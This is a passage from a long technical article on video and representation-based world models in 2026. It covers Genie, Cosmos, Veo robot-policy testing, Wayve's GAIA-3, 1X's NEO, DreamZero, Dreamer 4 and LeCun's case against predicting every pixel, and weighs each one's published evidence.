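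Other companies were working on similar systems in January 2026. Runway had introduced GWM-1 in December, which also generates video frame by frame as the user steers it. PixVerse, a Chinese video company, released R1 in January, which changes a running video in response to the user's instructions. TechRepublic had named an earlier tool, Mirage, as a comparable product in August 2025, and World Labs' RTFM is also similar. Since other companies could also generate video in real time, Google's main claim to a lead was how long its generated places stayed the same.

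### Worlds for training agents

DeepMind built Genie mainly to train other AI systems, although Project Genie makes it look like a toy or a game engine. In its account of Genie 2, Google DeepMind (2024) explained that agents acting in three-dimensional surroundings have lacked enough rich and varied places to practise. Programmers have to build each game or simulator by hand, and an agent trained in a few of them may fail in the next. A model that generates a new world from a sentence could supply as many as the agent needs. For this reason, Parker-Holder and Fruchter call world models a stepping stone to artificial general intelligence.

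The first Genie offered some evidence for a narrower claim, that an agent can learn from videos without recorded actions. Bruce and colleagues took videos of an expert playing CoinRun, a platform game that Genie had almost certainly never seen, and had the latent action model label each step with one of its eight codes. They then trained a policy to predict which code the expert would choose. The policy needed only 200 examples with real button presses to learn which button each code stood for. It then solved as many levels as a policy trained on the expert's real actions. The agent did not practise in a world that Genie had generated.

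DeepMind tested Genie 3 with SIMA, its general-purpose agent for 3D virtual worlds. The team generated several worlds, placed a recent version of SIMA in each and gave it goals to reach. SIMA responded to each frame with a movement command, and Genie 3 then generated the next frame. Genie 3 did not receive the goal, so it had to simulate the result of each movement and could not simply generate a video of SIMA succeeding.

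Parker-Holder and Fruchter report that SIMA could carry out longer sequences of actions because the worlds stayed consistent. They describe the experiment as a check that Genie's worlds would be suitable for future training, and they give no success rates. The announcement does not show that SIMA learned anything in these worlds, or that practice there would make it better anywhere else.

Genie 3 may be easier to use for testing agents than for training them. The Decoder points to its use for finding an agent's weaknesses, and promptable events are well suited to this. A tester could make it start snowing while the agent crosses a field, then run the same walk without snow. Scoring the result is harder than in an ordinary game, because a game program keeps a record of the world's state, including whether the agent has opened a door. Genie 3 only outputs images, so a person or another model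 has to judge success from the video. The tester also has to check whether the agent or Genie 3 caused a failure. For example, the agent may fail to open a door because the door disappeared while the agent was looking away.

### The Waymo World Model

Waymo, which shares a parent company with Google, gave Genie 3 its first serious industrial use in February 2026. It uses the Waymo World Model, a version of Genie 3 adapted to driving, to simulate events its cars almost never encounter, such as a tornado, an elephant in the road or snow on the Golden Gate Bridge.

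The main technical addition is lidar, a sensor that measures distances by timing the reflections of laser pulses. Waymo's cars use lidar alongside cameras, so a simulation has to supply data for both, and the two must agree. If the camera picture shows an elephant twelve metres ahead, the lidar points have to trace its outline at that distance. Waymo's version therefore converts the flat video into matching 3D lidar data. This partly departs from Genie's video-only approach, since distances are explicit geometry of the kind that Fei-Fei Li says renderers lack. The distances are still the model's estimates, though, rather than measurements of real objects.

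Waymo's engineers can change how the car drives in a simulation, for example to see what would have happened if it had braked earlier. They can also change the road layout and the behaviour of other vehicles, or describe the weather or time of day in words. The model can start from an ordinary phone or dashboard camera video. A smaller version needs less computing.

*Simulate real-world places with Project Genie and Street View* (Rivas, Herbert and Segaran, May 2026) cited Waymo's work as evidence that Genie had become a research tool. Waymo reportedly used the model to prepare for bringing its cars to 11 American cities. This use does not show that the simulations are accurate. Simulations of rare events are the hardest to check, because there are few or no real recordings to compare them with. A simulated tornado can reveal that the driving software responds badly when debris crosses the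 road, but a good result is weaker evidence that the car would cope with a real tornado.

### Genie 4

Google announced Genie 4 at the end of October 2026, first for selected testers, and opened it to AI Ultra subscribers on 18 November (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). It generates sound as well as video, including characters' speech, and users can edit the world in words as it runs, which the January prototype did not allow.

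Genie 4 also relies more on Google's language models. *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash breaks a complicated request into smaller steps, monitors the scene as Genie generates it and changes the steps if the user intervenes. Using Gemini to plan the events that Genie generates may help with long chains of cause and effect, which are hard to track from past frames alone.

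The published figures on duration conflict. Gangwar reports that Genie 4 keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, double the limit of Genie 3. The one-minute limit this implies for Genie 3 matches that model's one-minute memory, or the 60-second visits to Project Genie, but not the several minutes of consistency that Google claimed for it in 2025. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* puts continuous interaction at around a minute, compared with a few minutes in the Genie 3 announcement, and gives no resolution or frame rate. The Genie 4 model looks more realistic and responds to more kinds of instruction, but these figures don't show that a user can stay in its worlds any longer. Google DeepMind still lists drifting details and objects that fail to persist among the model's faults, especially in long sessions and after several edits.

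It also describes early experiments with robots. In one, the language model Gemini 4 Argon writes a detailed plan for a task and passes the steps as captions to Genie 4, which generates a video of a robot carrying them out. The video shows what success might look like, which could be useful as a goal or as training data. But the captions determine what the robot does. To test a real robot's policy, Genie would have to respond to the movements the policy outputs, including the bad ones.

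## World models for robots and vehicles

Companies that build robots and driverless cars use world models to make training data, to test a policy before it controls real hardware, and to choose the machine's next movement. Which errors matter depends on the use. If a model generates a video of a robot hand lifting a white mug but draws the mug blue, a robot that copies the hand's movements will still lift the mug. But if the mug in the video rises before the fingers have closed around it, a robot that copies the movements will fail to lift it, even though the video may look flawless.

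### Making training data with Cosmos

Robot makers often train a policy by imitation. People steer the robot by remote control, and a network learns to reproduce their movements from the camera images. These recordings are slow and expensive to make, and a policy trained at one table may fail at another.

NVIDIA offers its Cosmos models, first presented in *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025), as a way to get more use out of each recording. One model available in January 2026, Cosmos Transfer 2.5, changes how a video looks but keeps its layout. It takes a written description and a simplified copy of the original video, such as its outlines or a map of distances, and generates a realistic video that fits both.

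*World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025) describes a test on a two-armed robot with a camera on its head:

1. Operators recorded 100 demonstrations in which the robot put an apple into a bowl and set the bowl down. The apple and the bowl were always grey, and only their positions varied.
2. NVIDIA's team generated five new versions of each video, with different colours, tables, lighting and backgrounds.
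3. The team paired each new video with the original recorded movements and trained a policy on the enlarged collection.
4. The policy had three attempts in each of ten settings. One matched the recordings, and the other nine introduced changes such as a mangosteen in place of the apple.

The policy succeeded in 24 of 30 attempts. A policy trained only on the original videos succeeded once, and one also trained on standard variations in brightness, colour and blur succeeded five times. That gap is far too large to be luck, but three attempts per setting are too few to show which changes were hard. For example, the robot succeeded only once with a beige tablecloth, but all three times when the team combined that tablecloth with the mangosteen and an orange bowl.

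Matching the generated video to the recorded movement matters most. An impossible skin texture on an apple does no harm, but if the generated bowl sits three centimetres to the left of the real one, the recorded movement is wrong for it and the policy learns to miss. NVIDIA's team therefore made the generated video follow the outlines throughout the original frame and a blurred copy of the robot.

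This method adds new appearances but no new movements. To add movements, a developer can have Cosmos Predict 2.5 generate a video of a robot following an instruction for which no recording exists. A second network then estimates the movements that would produce the video. If the video's physics is wrong, the policy learns the wrong movements. For example, if a generated towel folds itself, the policy learns gestures that would not fold a real one.

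The paper's evidence for this second method is weaker. NVIDIA used two AI models to check whether the generated videos followed their instructions. For the same videos with unfamiliar objects, GPT-4o gave a score of 91.8% and Qwen2.5-VL only 69.4%. A video can also follow its instruction while showing movements that no robot could carry out.

For driving, Cosmos generates matching views from seven cameras, using a map that marks the lanes and the positions of vehicles and pedestrians. NVIDIA's team ran detection software on the generated video to check whether everything appeared where the map placed it. The lane detector scored 0.637 on both generated and real video. The detector for vehicles and other objects scored 0.394 on generated video, compared with 0.476 on real video. The lower score matters if the video is used for training, because a misplaced car teaches the driving system to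 see a car where there is none.

### Testing a policy inside Veo

A robot developer may have eight versions of a policy and want to know which is best. Testing them on real robots takes hundreds of trials, and some situations are too dangerous to set up. Google DeepMind's robotics team built a simulator for these tests from Veo 2, an earlier version of Google's video generator, and described it in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). The simulator's videos respond to the policy's movements, unlike Genie 4's captioned robot videos.

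The policy receives an instruction and pictures from four cameras, one above the table, one at the side and one on each wrist. It outputs a short sequence of movements. Veo, which the team had trained further on robot recordings, generates what the four cameras would capture as the robot made those movements. The policy responds to the generated pictures with more movements, and the process repeats for eight seconds. A person then watches the video and marks it as a success or a failure.

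The team compared eight versions of a vision-language-action policy on five tasks, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Some instructions contained spelling mistakes or were in another language. Including later tests in altered scenes, the study used more than 1,600 trials on real robots. The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately, but its success rates were consistently lower than the real ones. A developer could therefore use them to choose between two versions, but not to tell a customer how often the robot will succeed.

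*Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, states that video models can avoid the cost of real trials without making the results less reliable. DeepMind's figures support the narrower claim that the comparisons are reliable.

The team also tested scenes unlike the training data. It used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to pick up, then built the same scenes on a real table. For the strongest policy, the simulator correctly predicted that the toys would affect performance least and the unfamiliar object most. Simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86 across the types of change, but this figure is imprecise because it comes from so few conditions.

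The study also reports a mean maximum rank violation of 0.06 for this policy. This metric averages, across conditions, the largest difference in real success rate between each condition and any other that the simulator ranked in the wrong order relative to it. Suppose a policy really succeeds 60%, 50% and 20% of the time under three conditions, and the simulator swaps the first two. Those two each have a violation of 0.10 and the third has none, so the mean is (0.10 + 0.10 + 0) / 3, or about 0.07. A score of 0.06 therefore suggests that the simulator misordered only conditions with similar real success rates.

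The team also used Veo to look for dangerous behaviour. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand. It also closed a laptop on instruction while a pair of scissors was still lying inside. The real robot did the same when the team rebuilt the scenes with props. False alarms are tolerable in this kind of search because each requires only one check on a real robot. The search can't show that a policy is safe, because the simulator may fail to generate an accident that the policy would cause.

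Appearance matters more in testing than in planning, because the policy reacts to what it sees. If a table flickers in the generated video in a way no real camera would record, a good policy could fail. Contact matters too, and Veo handled it badly with small objects. In one video, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. If every generated object is a little too slippery, all the policies will look worse than they are, but their ranking may still be correct. The ranking will be wrong if only thin objects are too slippery, because the simulator will then favour whichever policy grips them hardest.

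### GAIA-3 and simulators that run in real time

Wayve, a British developer of self-driving software, has built a series of world models for the same purpose. It launched GAIA-3 on 2 December 2025, according to MarkLines' *Wayve, UK, launches GAIA-3, to evaluate and validate autonomous driving AI safely*. The previous version, described in *GAIA-2* (2025), already generated matching views from several cameras for roads in Britain, the United States and Germany. EVMagz reports that GAIA-3 has 15 billion parameters, about twice as many as GAIA-2, and learned from about ten times as much data.

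GAIA-3 generates "what-if" versions of dangerous situations, such as a near miss in which the car brakes half a second later than it did. The other road users must respond realistically, because a reckless driving policy will look safe if an oncoming driver always swerves in time. A visual error such as the wrong shade of tarmac matters much less, although Wayve also uses GAIA-3 to test whether its software copes with changes in appearance.

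There is much less public evidence for GAIA-3 than for the Veo simulator. EVMagz says that Wayve's internal tests now track real driving more closely, but gives no figures. Waymo (2026) uses its version of Genie 3 for similar tests and likewise presents its model through example videos. Wayve (2023) named LeCun as one of its investors when it published its report on the first GAIA, although his 2026 slides say that a world model should not be a video generator.

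NVIDIA's *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* (November 2026) describes one such simulator for robots, which generates eight frames in 166 milliseconds on a single processor. At 30 frames per second, those frames last 267 milliseconds, so the simulation can keep up with a robot moving at normal speed.

NVIDIA's team also had to stop the model from learning the outcome from its captions. In one example, a gripper picks up a pair of slippers, and the original caption said so. A model trained on such captions might show a successful lift whatever the gripper does. The team rewrote the captions to describe only the starting scene, so the new caption says that the slippers are on the floor by the cabinet.

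A related NVIDIA model can work alongside a conventional physics simulator, which keeps track of the objects while the network makes the pictures realistic. This avoids much of the invented physics, but someone has to build the objects in the simulator first. According to the paper, tests with actual policies are still needed to show whether any of these simulators is good enough to evaluate policies.

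### Choosing actions: 1X's NEO

Most general-purpose robot policies in January 2026 were vision-language-action models (VLAs). Developers build them by taking a network trained on pictures and text and training it further to output movements. The initial training gives the network broad knowledge of what things are. A robot can move a cola can to a picture of Taylor Swift because the network recognises her and has learned from robot recordings how to move a can. It will probably fail to untie a shoelace if no recording shows how, because still pictures and text contain little about how a lace moves when pulled.

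Video contains much more of that information. 1X (2026) therefore built its policy for the humanoid robot NEO around a video generator, in two stages:

1. A video model with 14 billion parameters receives a camera image and an instruction, and generates five seconds of NEO carrying out the task.
2. An *inverse dynamics model* compares frames from the video and infers the movements that would take NEO from one to the next.

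1X started with a video model that had already learned from internet video. It trained the model on 900 hours of video that people had filmed from their own point of view, then on 70 hours of recordings from its NEO robot, almost all of which showed NEO picking up and placing objects. The inverse dynamics model, which works out the movements the robot then carries out, learned from another 400 hours of robot data. This data could include aimless movements because the model only has to learn which movement produces which change in the picture.

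1X tested NEO on tasks such as ironing a shirt, opening a sliding door and scrubbing a dish, 30 times each. NEO completed several tasks for which it had no robot training data, but pouring and drawing remained difficult. Success depended largely on the quality of the generated video. When the video was visibly wrong, for example showing NEO picking up the whole tissue box instead of pulling out a tissue, the robot almost never succeeded. Generating eight videos and carrying out the best one raised success at pulling out a tissue from 30% to 45%.

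NEO sometimes failed at a task even when the generated video looked right. The video model had learned mostly from single-camera footage, which gives poor information about depth, so the real hand sometimes stopped short of an object that the generated hand had reached. A depth error of a few centimetres could make NEO miss the object, while a wrong texture would not have mattered.

The system was also slow, taking 11 seconds to generate five seconds of video and another second to extract the movements. If someone moved the cup in the meantime, NEO would reach for the place where it had been. 1X's press release said that the update let NEO turn "any request into an AI capability on demand". The published trials support a smaller claim, that NEO could attempt many short tasks without specific training and succeed at some.

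### Predicting video and actions together: DreamZero

A *world action model* does both of 1X's steps in one network, whereas a VLA produces the movements directly. The best-known example is DreamZero, which Ye, Ge and colleagues, all at NVIDIA, presented in February 2026 in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*.

In symbols, let o be the camera images so far, o′ the images to come, a the robot's next movements and c the instruction. Leaving out the robot's joint positions, which both kinds of model may also receive, the two estimate:

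VLA: p(a | o, c)

World action model: p(o′, a | o, c) = p(o′ | o, c) × p(a | o, o′)

The last two factors are 1X's two stages, which produce first the video and then the movements that fit it. DreamZero's developers trained one network to produce both because they expected the video and movements to match better that way.

The network started as a 14-billion-parameter video generator trained on internet data, and it learns by removing noise. Suppose the gripper's opening at some moment in a recording is 0.8. Training mixes this value with a random number, say −0.4. An equal mixture is 0.2, and the network has to predict the difference between the true value and the noise, which is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. Adding half of that difference to the mixture gives 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, the correct opening. The network does this at the same time for every number in a compressed video clip and in the movements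 that go with it.

While the robot is working, the network turns pure noise into 1.6 seconds of video and movements. The robot starts carrying out the movements while the network generates the next set. Real camera images then replace the generated ones in the network's memory, which prevents a mistake in one clip from becoming the starting point for the next, as it would in Genie.

A planner such as V-JEPA 2's predicts the results of many possible actions and compares them, whereas DreamZero predicts one future along with the movements to reach it. This avoids the search, but the network cannot predict what would happen if the robot did something else. 1X's method of choosing among eight videos is slightly closer to planning.

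Ye and colleagues trained DreamZero on about 500 hours of recordings of the two-armed AgiBot G1 robot in 22 places, including homes, shops and restaurants. They tested it in unfamiliar places with unfamiliar objects, 80 times on tasks like those in the recordings and 80 times on new ones such as ironing and untying shoelaces. They trained a second version on Droid, the public collection of robot-arm recordings that Meta used for V-JEPA 2. "Progress" in the table includes partial credit for unfinished tasks.

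| Test | DreamZero | Best VLA |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot, familiar tasks: progress | 62.2% | 27.4% |
| AgiBot, new tasks: progress | 39.5% | 16.3% |
| Single arm, new tasks: progress | 49% | 33% |
| Single arm, new tasks: full success | 22.5% | 12.5% |

The VLAs in the table had already learned from thousands of hours of other robot recordings. VLAs that learned from the same 500 hours as DreamZero and no other robot data made almost no progress, which is good evidence that starting from a video model helps. The difference in the last row, nine successes in 40 attempts against five, could easily be chance.

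Partial credit also inflates the VLAs' scores. They often reached for the nearest object and tried to grasp it regardless of the instruction, and this counted as some progress on the task.

### Cosmos 3 and the comparison with VLAs

*Cosmos 3* (2026) describes NVIDIA's next major model, which combines the jobs in one network. It can generate the video that results from a scene and a sequence of movements, as a simulator does, infer the movements from a video, or generate both video and movements from an instruction. NVIDIA trained a version of the smaller Cosmos 3 model on Droid and compared it with other policies on RoboLab, a set of 120 simulated tasks. The same policies also appear on RoboArena, where robot laboratories choose their own tasks and compare two policies at a time on real arms, without knowing which is which.

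| Policy | Type | RoboLab success, detailed instructions | RoboArena rating, 30 May 2026 | RoboArena comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 3 Nano | World action model | 39.7% | 1870 | 20 |
| DreamZero | World action model | 23.9% | 1732 | 211 |
| π0.5 | VLA | 28.1% | 1555 | 799 |

World action models do not lead on every benchmark. π0.5 did slightly better than DreamZero on RoboLab, but DreamZero was well ahead on RoboArena, which probably deserves more weight because its results come from real robots in many different rooms. Cosmos 3's first place on RoboArena was provisional. It rested on 20 comparisons, and the model's 85-point lead over the second-placed policy, Spirit v1.6, was smaller than the uncertainty in its own rating.

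Another RoboLab result helps explain Cosmos 3's lead. Before adapting the model to Droid, NVIDIA had trained it on recordings of movement by many kinds of robot, as well as cars, cameras and people. A version that skipped this stage scored 30.2%, only slightly more than π0.5. Learning from video therefore seems to have made up for a lot of missing robot data, but most of Cosmos 3's lead over π0.5 came from the movement recordings.

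### Robot data, speed and invented physics

Scarce robot data is still a problem for all these systems, even if video reduces it. Ye and colleagues used recordings without movement data to try to improve DreamZero on nine new tasks. Twenty minutes of video of another robot raised its average progress from 38.3% to 55.4%, and twelve minutes of video of people raised it to 54.3%. If further tests confirm these gains, developers could use the enormous supply of video of people doing housework. But each average has a standard error of 8 to 10 points, so the gains are promising, though not yet established.

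The variety of the training data also matters. In a smaller experiment, DreamZero reached 50% progress on simple tasks after training on 500 hours of varied recordings, but only 33% after training on 500 hours with many repetitions of the same 70 tasks. A robot maker might therefore do better to record many different chores than to record a few chores many times.

Inference speed improved quickly in 2026. DreamZero at first needed 5.7 seconds to produce each set of movements on one processor. Its developers reduced this to 150 milliseconds, partly by using two of NVIDIA's most powerful processors and partly by removing the noise in a single step. On a table-clearing task, going from four steps to one lowered progress from 83% to 52%, though special training for the single step raised it to 74%. VLAs can produce new movements more than 20 times a second on a consumer graphics card, compared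 with about seven times for DreamZero on its two processors, so VLAs still have the advantage in a cheap robot that has to react fast.

Physically impossible predictions are harder to fix. According to Mei and colleagues, one of the main obstacles to using video models in robots is that objects in the generated video appear, disappear or deform impossibly. Most of DreamZero's failures began when the network generated an incorrect video of the future and the robot followed it. Larger models make fewer such errors. A version of DreamZero with 5 billion parameters reached 21% progress, compared with 50% for the 14-billion version.

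Better video may not show how much force a robot is applying, because a hand holding a paper cup gently can look the same as one about to crush it. Ye and colleagues chose the name "world action model" over "video action model" partly because future versions might also predict touch and force. They say DreamZero's current weaknesses include tasks that need sub-centimetre accuracy, such as inserting a key.

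Demonstrations have become less narrow since January 2026. NVIDIA's apple-and-bowl robot stood at one table and 1X's videos lasted five seconds, while DreamZero worked in places that were not in its training data and RoboArena draws on many laboratories. Most tasks are still short, though, and clear instructions help a great deal. When RoboLab's instructions were vague, Cosmos 3's success rate fell from 39.7% to 20.6%, and on the most complex tasks it was 4.1%.

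## LeCun's argument against predicting every detail, and the tests of it

LeCun argues that no model can predict everything a camera will see, which is what video generators are built to do. If he is right, their videos should contain invented physics, and AMI's models should do better because they aren't built to predict every detail.

LeCun made this argument in his January interview with MIT Technology Review, and AMI Labs gives a shorter version on its website. It has five steps:

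1. Much of what cameras and other sensors record is unpredictable.
2. A generative model has to predict it anyway, because its output is the data itself.
3. The model therefore fails, or wastes capacity on details that don't matter.
4. A model that predicts representations can leave those details out.
5. So a model that predicts representations is the better basis for acting.

The third step has stronger and weaker versions. LeCun told the magazine that a generative model that tries to predict every detail of the future will fail. On its website, AMI claims only that generative approaches "do not work well" on such data. The point about wasted capacity is weaker still, but it could support the argument if the stronger claims were wrong.

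The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports that LeCun used the example of a dropped bottle at a Paris conference in 2026. Anyone can predict that the bottle will fall and perhaps splash, but nobody can predict every droplet. A language model can score every word in its vocabulary as a possible next word because the list is finite. He argued that a model predicting the next frame of a video pixel by pixel has no such list and ends up with a blurry average.

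### A ball that goes left or right

A picture of three pixels is enough to reproduce the blur. A white ball (1) on a black background (0) starts in the middle and moves left or right with equal chance, so the next frame is either (1, 0, 0) or (0, 0, 1). Suppose that training measures the error as the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and actual pixels.

| Prediction | Error if the ball goes left | Error if it goes right | Average error |
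|---|---|---|---|
| Ball on the left: (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Grey on both sides: (0.5, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The grey guess has the lowest average error of any single guess, so the model learns to make it, even though the ball never looks like that.

A model that *samples* avoids the blur. It learns how likely each future is and draws one at random, so half its pictures show a sharp ball on the left and half show one on the right. It has to sample the pixels together, because if it sampled each side separately, with a 50% chance of a ball on each, a quarter of its pictures would contain two balls and a quarter none. Generators reduce this problem by forming a picture over several rounds, so that each part can adjust to the others.

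A JEPA that makes a single prediction has the same problem in representation space. When the ball is equally likely to be rising or falling, the JEPA's best prediction is a ball that has not moved. This average is harder to notice than a grey smudge because it looks like an ordinary state of the world, and a planner that relies on it will plan for a ball in the middle.

One solution is for the encoder to drop the direction and give both outcomes the same representation, meaning roughly "the ball has left the middle". The prediction is then perfect. That is enough for an agent that wants to walk through the middle, but a goalkeeper needs to know which way the ball went. The other solution is to represent the uncertainty, for example by giving the predictor an extra input that selects one of the possible futures. The JEPA then also samples, but in representation space. V-JEPA 2-AC and LeWorldModel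 do not do this, and each makes only one prediction for a given sequence of actions.

LeCun's argument therefore combines two choices that developers can make separately: whether a model predicts pixels or representations, and whether it samples or makes a single guess, which causes the blur.

### What a generator has to get right

Few people would dispute the first step, but how much is unpredictable depends on what the model knows. LeCun's second example in Paris was a camera panning across a room. A model can't know what will come into view unless it has recently seen the room. Knowing the action also helps. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) point out in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* that a model has to allow for a wider range of outcomes when it isn't told what the player did.

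The second step is wrong as stated. A generator that samples has to produce droplets, but they only need to form a plausible splash. Today's generators also work with a compressed form of the image rather than pixel by pixel. For example, the first Genie chose its tokens from a fixed list, so it could score its options much as a language model does. But the compressed form must still hold enough detail to redraw the picture, including a splash that may never matter to any agent.

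In *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence*, Yue, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe a video generator as an implicit world model that works out the next state and a renderer that turns that state into a picture. If that is right, the renderer mostly handles the droplets, and they do the world model little harm. But Yue and colleagues concede that the state is only implicit and that in practice the network works as one whole, so their description is more a way of thinking about generators than a finding about them.

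### Physical accuracy in generated video

LeCun's claim that generative models fail is easier to test. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025) introduced the best-known benchmark, Physics-IQ. It contains films of 66 real experiments with solids, liquids, heat, light and magnets, each filmed twice from three angles. A model receives a description and either the first three seconds of a film or just the last frame of those three seconds, and has to generate the next five seconds.

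Software compares the generated video with the real film in four ways: where something moves, where and when it moves, where and how much it moves, and how far the pixels differ. Two real films of the same experiment do not match exactly, so the similarity between them sets the highest score expected of a model. If the movement in a generated video overlaps with the real movement by 0.3, and the two real films overlap by 0.6, the model scores 0.3 / 0.6, or 50%, on that measure.

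The first results, in early 2025, were poor. Google's VideoPoet led the project's leaderboard, *Physics IQ Benchmark*, with 29.5%, and Pika 1.0 scored 13.0%. Models whose videos looked more realistic were not reliably more accurate.

Part of those scores turned out to measure something else. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, checked the 198 test videos and found unclear descriptions in 69 of them and movement unrelated to the experiment in 59. One description left out how fast a tennis ball was rolling towards a rubber duck, and a model made the ball stop short. The team rewrote the descriptions, removed the stray movement and scored six newer models again:

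- Wan 2.2 fell from first place to third, behind Grok Imagine Video and HunyuanVideo 1.5.
- NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 Nano rose from fifth to fourth, and OpenAI's Sora 2 from sixth to fifth.
- P-Video dropped from fourth to last.

These latest rankings evidently depend a good deal on how the testers word the task. The corrections also changed the scale, so the new scores cannot be compared with VideoPoet's 29.5% to measure progress. A commercial model's score may not stay valid for long. Sora 2, for example, did notably worse in April 2026 than in October 2025.

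Another weakness of the benchmark is that it compares each video with only one recorded outcome. In the three-pixel example, a model that samples will put the ball on the wrong side half the time, so its average pixel error is 1. The grey smudge has a lower error, 0.5, even though it is an impossible picture and all the model's samples are possible. Rädsch and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark can penalise plausible outcomes that differ from the recorded one. Their new descriptions reduce the problem because they are meant to give a person enough information to predict the result with confidence.

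Current generators do not produce the blur LeCun described, so the strong version of his third step is false. They do get physics wrong, but Physics-IQ mostly tests predictable outcomes, and the unpredictability of droplets cannot directly explain a mistake about a falling domino. The generators may have used capacity on appearance that they needed for physics, as in the weak version, or they may just need more or better data, and the benchmark cannot show which explanation is right.

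Meta's researchers have produced some evidence for the weak version. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the physics of video generation with VJEPA-2 reward signal*, used V-JEPA 2 to guide the video generator MAGI-1 towards more plausible videos. This improved physical plausibility by about 6% and won a Physics-IQ contest that year. A follow-up, *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (2026), reports substantial gains on Physics-IQ and another test, without further training.

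V-JEPA 2 therefore contained physical information that the generator was not using well. But this kind of guidance can only find videos that the generator can make, so the generator could already produce better physics but did not do so reliably. V-JEPA 2 also had gaps, particularly about weight and friction. The experiments support combining the two kinds of model at least as much as choosing between them.

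### Dreamer 4: learning to act from reconstructed video

The Dreamer systems are the main evidence against LeCun's argument, which implies that a network that learns by reproducing images should be a poor basis for acting. Dreamer 3, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), was the first program to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without recordings of human players. Its developers switched off parts of its training in turn and found that it relied mostly on reconstructing what it saw and much less on the game's rewards.

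Dreamer 3 practised in the real game. Dreamer 4 learns only from recordings, as a robot might have to if its mistakes were expensive. Hafner and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained it in three stages:

1. A tokenizer with 400 million parameters learns to compress each frame, and a decoder learns to redraw the frame from the compressed version. During training the team hides up to 90% of the picture.
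2. A dynamics model with 1.6 billion parameters learns to produce the next compressed frame from the earlier ones and the player's mouse and keyboard actions. It starts from random noise, so it samples. It needs four rounds per frame, where comparable models often need 64 or more.
3. A policy first learns to imitate the recorded players, then improves by trial and error inside the dynamics model, which also learns to predict rewards. The policy never touches the real game during training.

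Dreamer 4 learned from 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play. Finding a diamond takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and some 24,000 actions, because they first have to gather materials and make a series of tools. The team tested Dreamer 4 in 1,000 one-hour games, each in a new random world. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in seven (0.7%). No earlier agent had found a diamond after learning only from recordings. A vision-language-action model based on Google's Gemma 3 and trained on the same recordings made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games. OpenAI's earlier agent, which had a hundred times as much data, rarely got beyond making sticks.

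Part of this came from practice inside the model. Dreamer 4 did better and worked faster than a version that only imitated the players, and the gap was widest for the hardest items. But the team helped the agent by telling it which item to work on next, much as Meta's team gave V-JEPA 2-AC pictures of intermediate goals.

People also played inside Dreamer 4, which tests its predictions more directly. A player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, but only 5 in the larger version of Oasis, a rival Minecraft model. Oasis tended to finish structures by itself after the player placed a few blocks. Dreamer 4 ran at 21 frames a second on one processor, but its memory covers only 9.6 seconds, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes changed into others.

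The model also learned how actions affect the picture from a small amount of video with recorded actions, which matters for robots because most video has none. With actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, its predictions kept 85% of the benefit of having all the actions on one measure of picture accuracy and all of the benefit on another. In a separate test, the team supplied actions only from Minecraft's ordinary landscape. The model still kept about three quarters or more of the benefit in two strange regions that it had seen only in video without actions.

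Dreamer 4 shows that reconstruction and sampling can support control over thousands of steps. DreamZero, whose network began as a video generator, provides similar evidence from real robots. Neither result fully refutes LeCun's argument. Dreamer 4 predicts in a compressed space, as he recommends, but that space is designed for reconstructing images. Its control results also come from Minecraft, whose blocky graphics and fixed rules leave far less unpredictable detail than a kitchen has. The Dreamer 4 team also trained the model on robot video, and people could steer the generated arm to lift objects or flip a bowl, but the team did not test this on a real robot.

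### What a representation can afford to lose

A representation can leave details out, as the fourth step requires, but a JEPA's training rewards it for dropping what it cannot predict, which may differ from what the agent does not need. Nobody can predict where the droplets from LeCun's bottle will land, yet a robot needs their locations to mop them up. It can look again after the splash, but this helps only if its encoder still represents droplets. On real robot video, AMI's H-JEPA at first represented the room, which was predictable, but not the robot's arm.

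Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, turn this trade-off into mathematics. They measure a planner's *regret*, which is how much less likely its chosen action is to reach the goal than the best possible action. For a single step, leaving out some constants, they prove that:

regret ≤ C × √( σ²(k+1) + σ²(k+2) + … + S(k, n) )

Here k is the number of values in the representation and n is the number of training examples. Each σ is the strength of one pattern that links what the agent sees now to what it will see after an action, and the σ values are ordered from strongest to weakest. A representation with k values can keep the k strongest patterns, and the formula adds up the rest as lost information. S is the error from learning with limited data. It grows with k, because a larger representation is harder to learn, and shrinks with n.

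Suppose there are four patterns, with squared strengths of 1, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.05, and each value in the representation adds 0.08 to S.

| Values kept | Lost information | Error from limited data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Two values are best here. In the last row, the model predicts the raw input, so it loses nothing but has the most to learn.

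The theory supports moderate compression, with three reservations. It gives only an upper limit on regret, and a higher limit does not prove that a model will do worse. The disadvantage of raw prediction also shrinks as data grow, and video generators learn from enormous amounts. The theorem's version for multi-step plans assumes that each action has exactly one possible outcome, which excludes the ball that could go either way and the kind of uncertainty LeCun's argument depends on.

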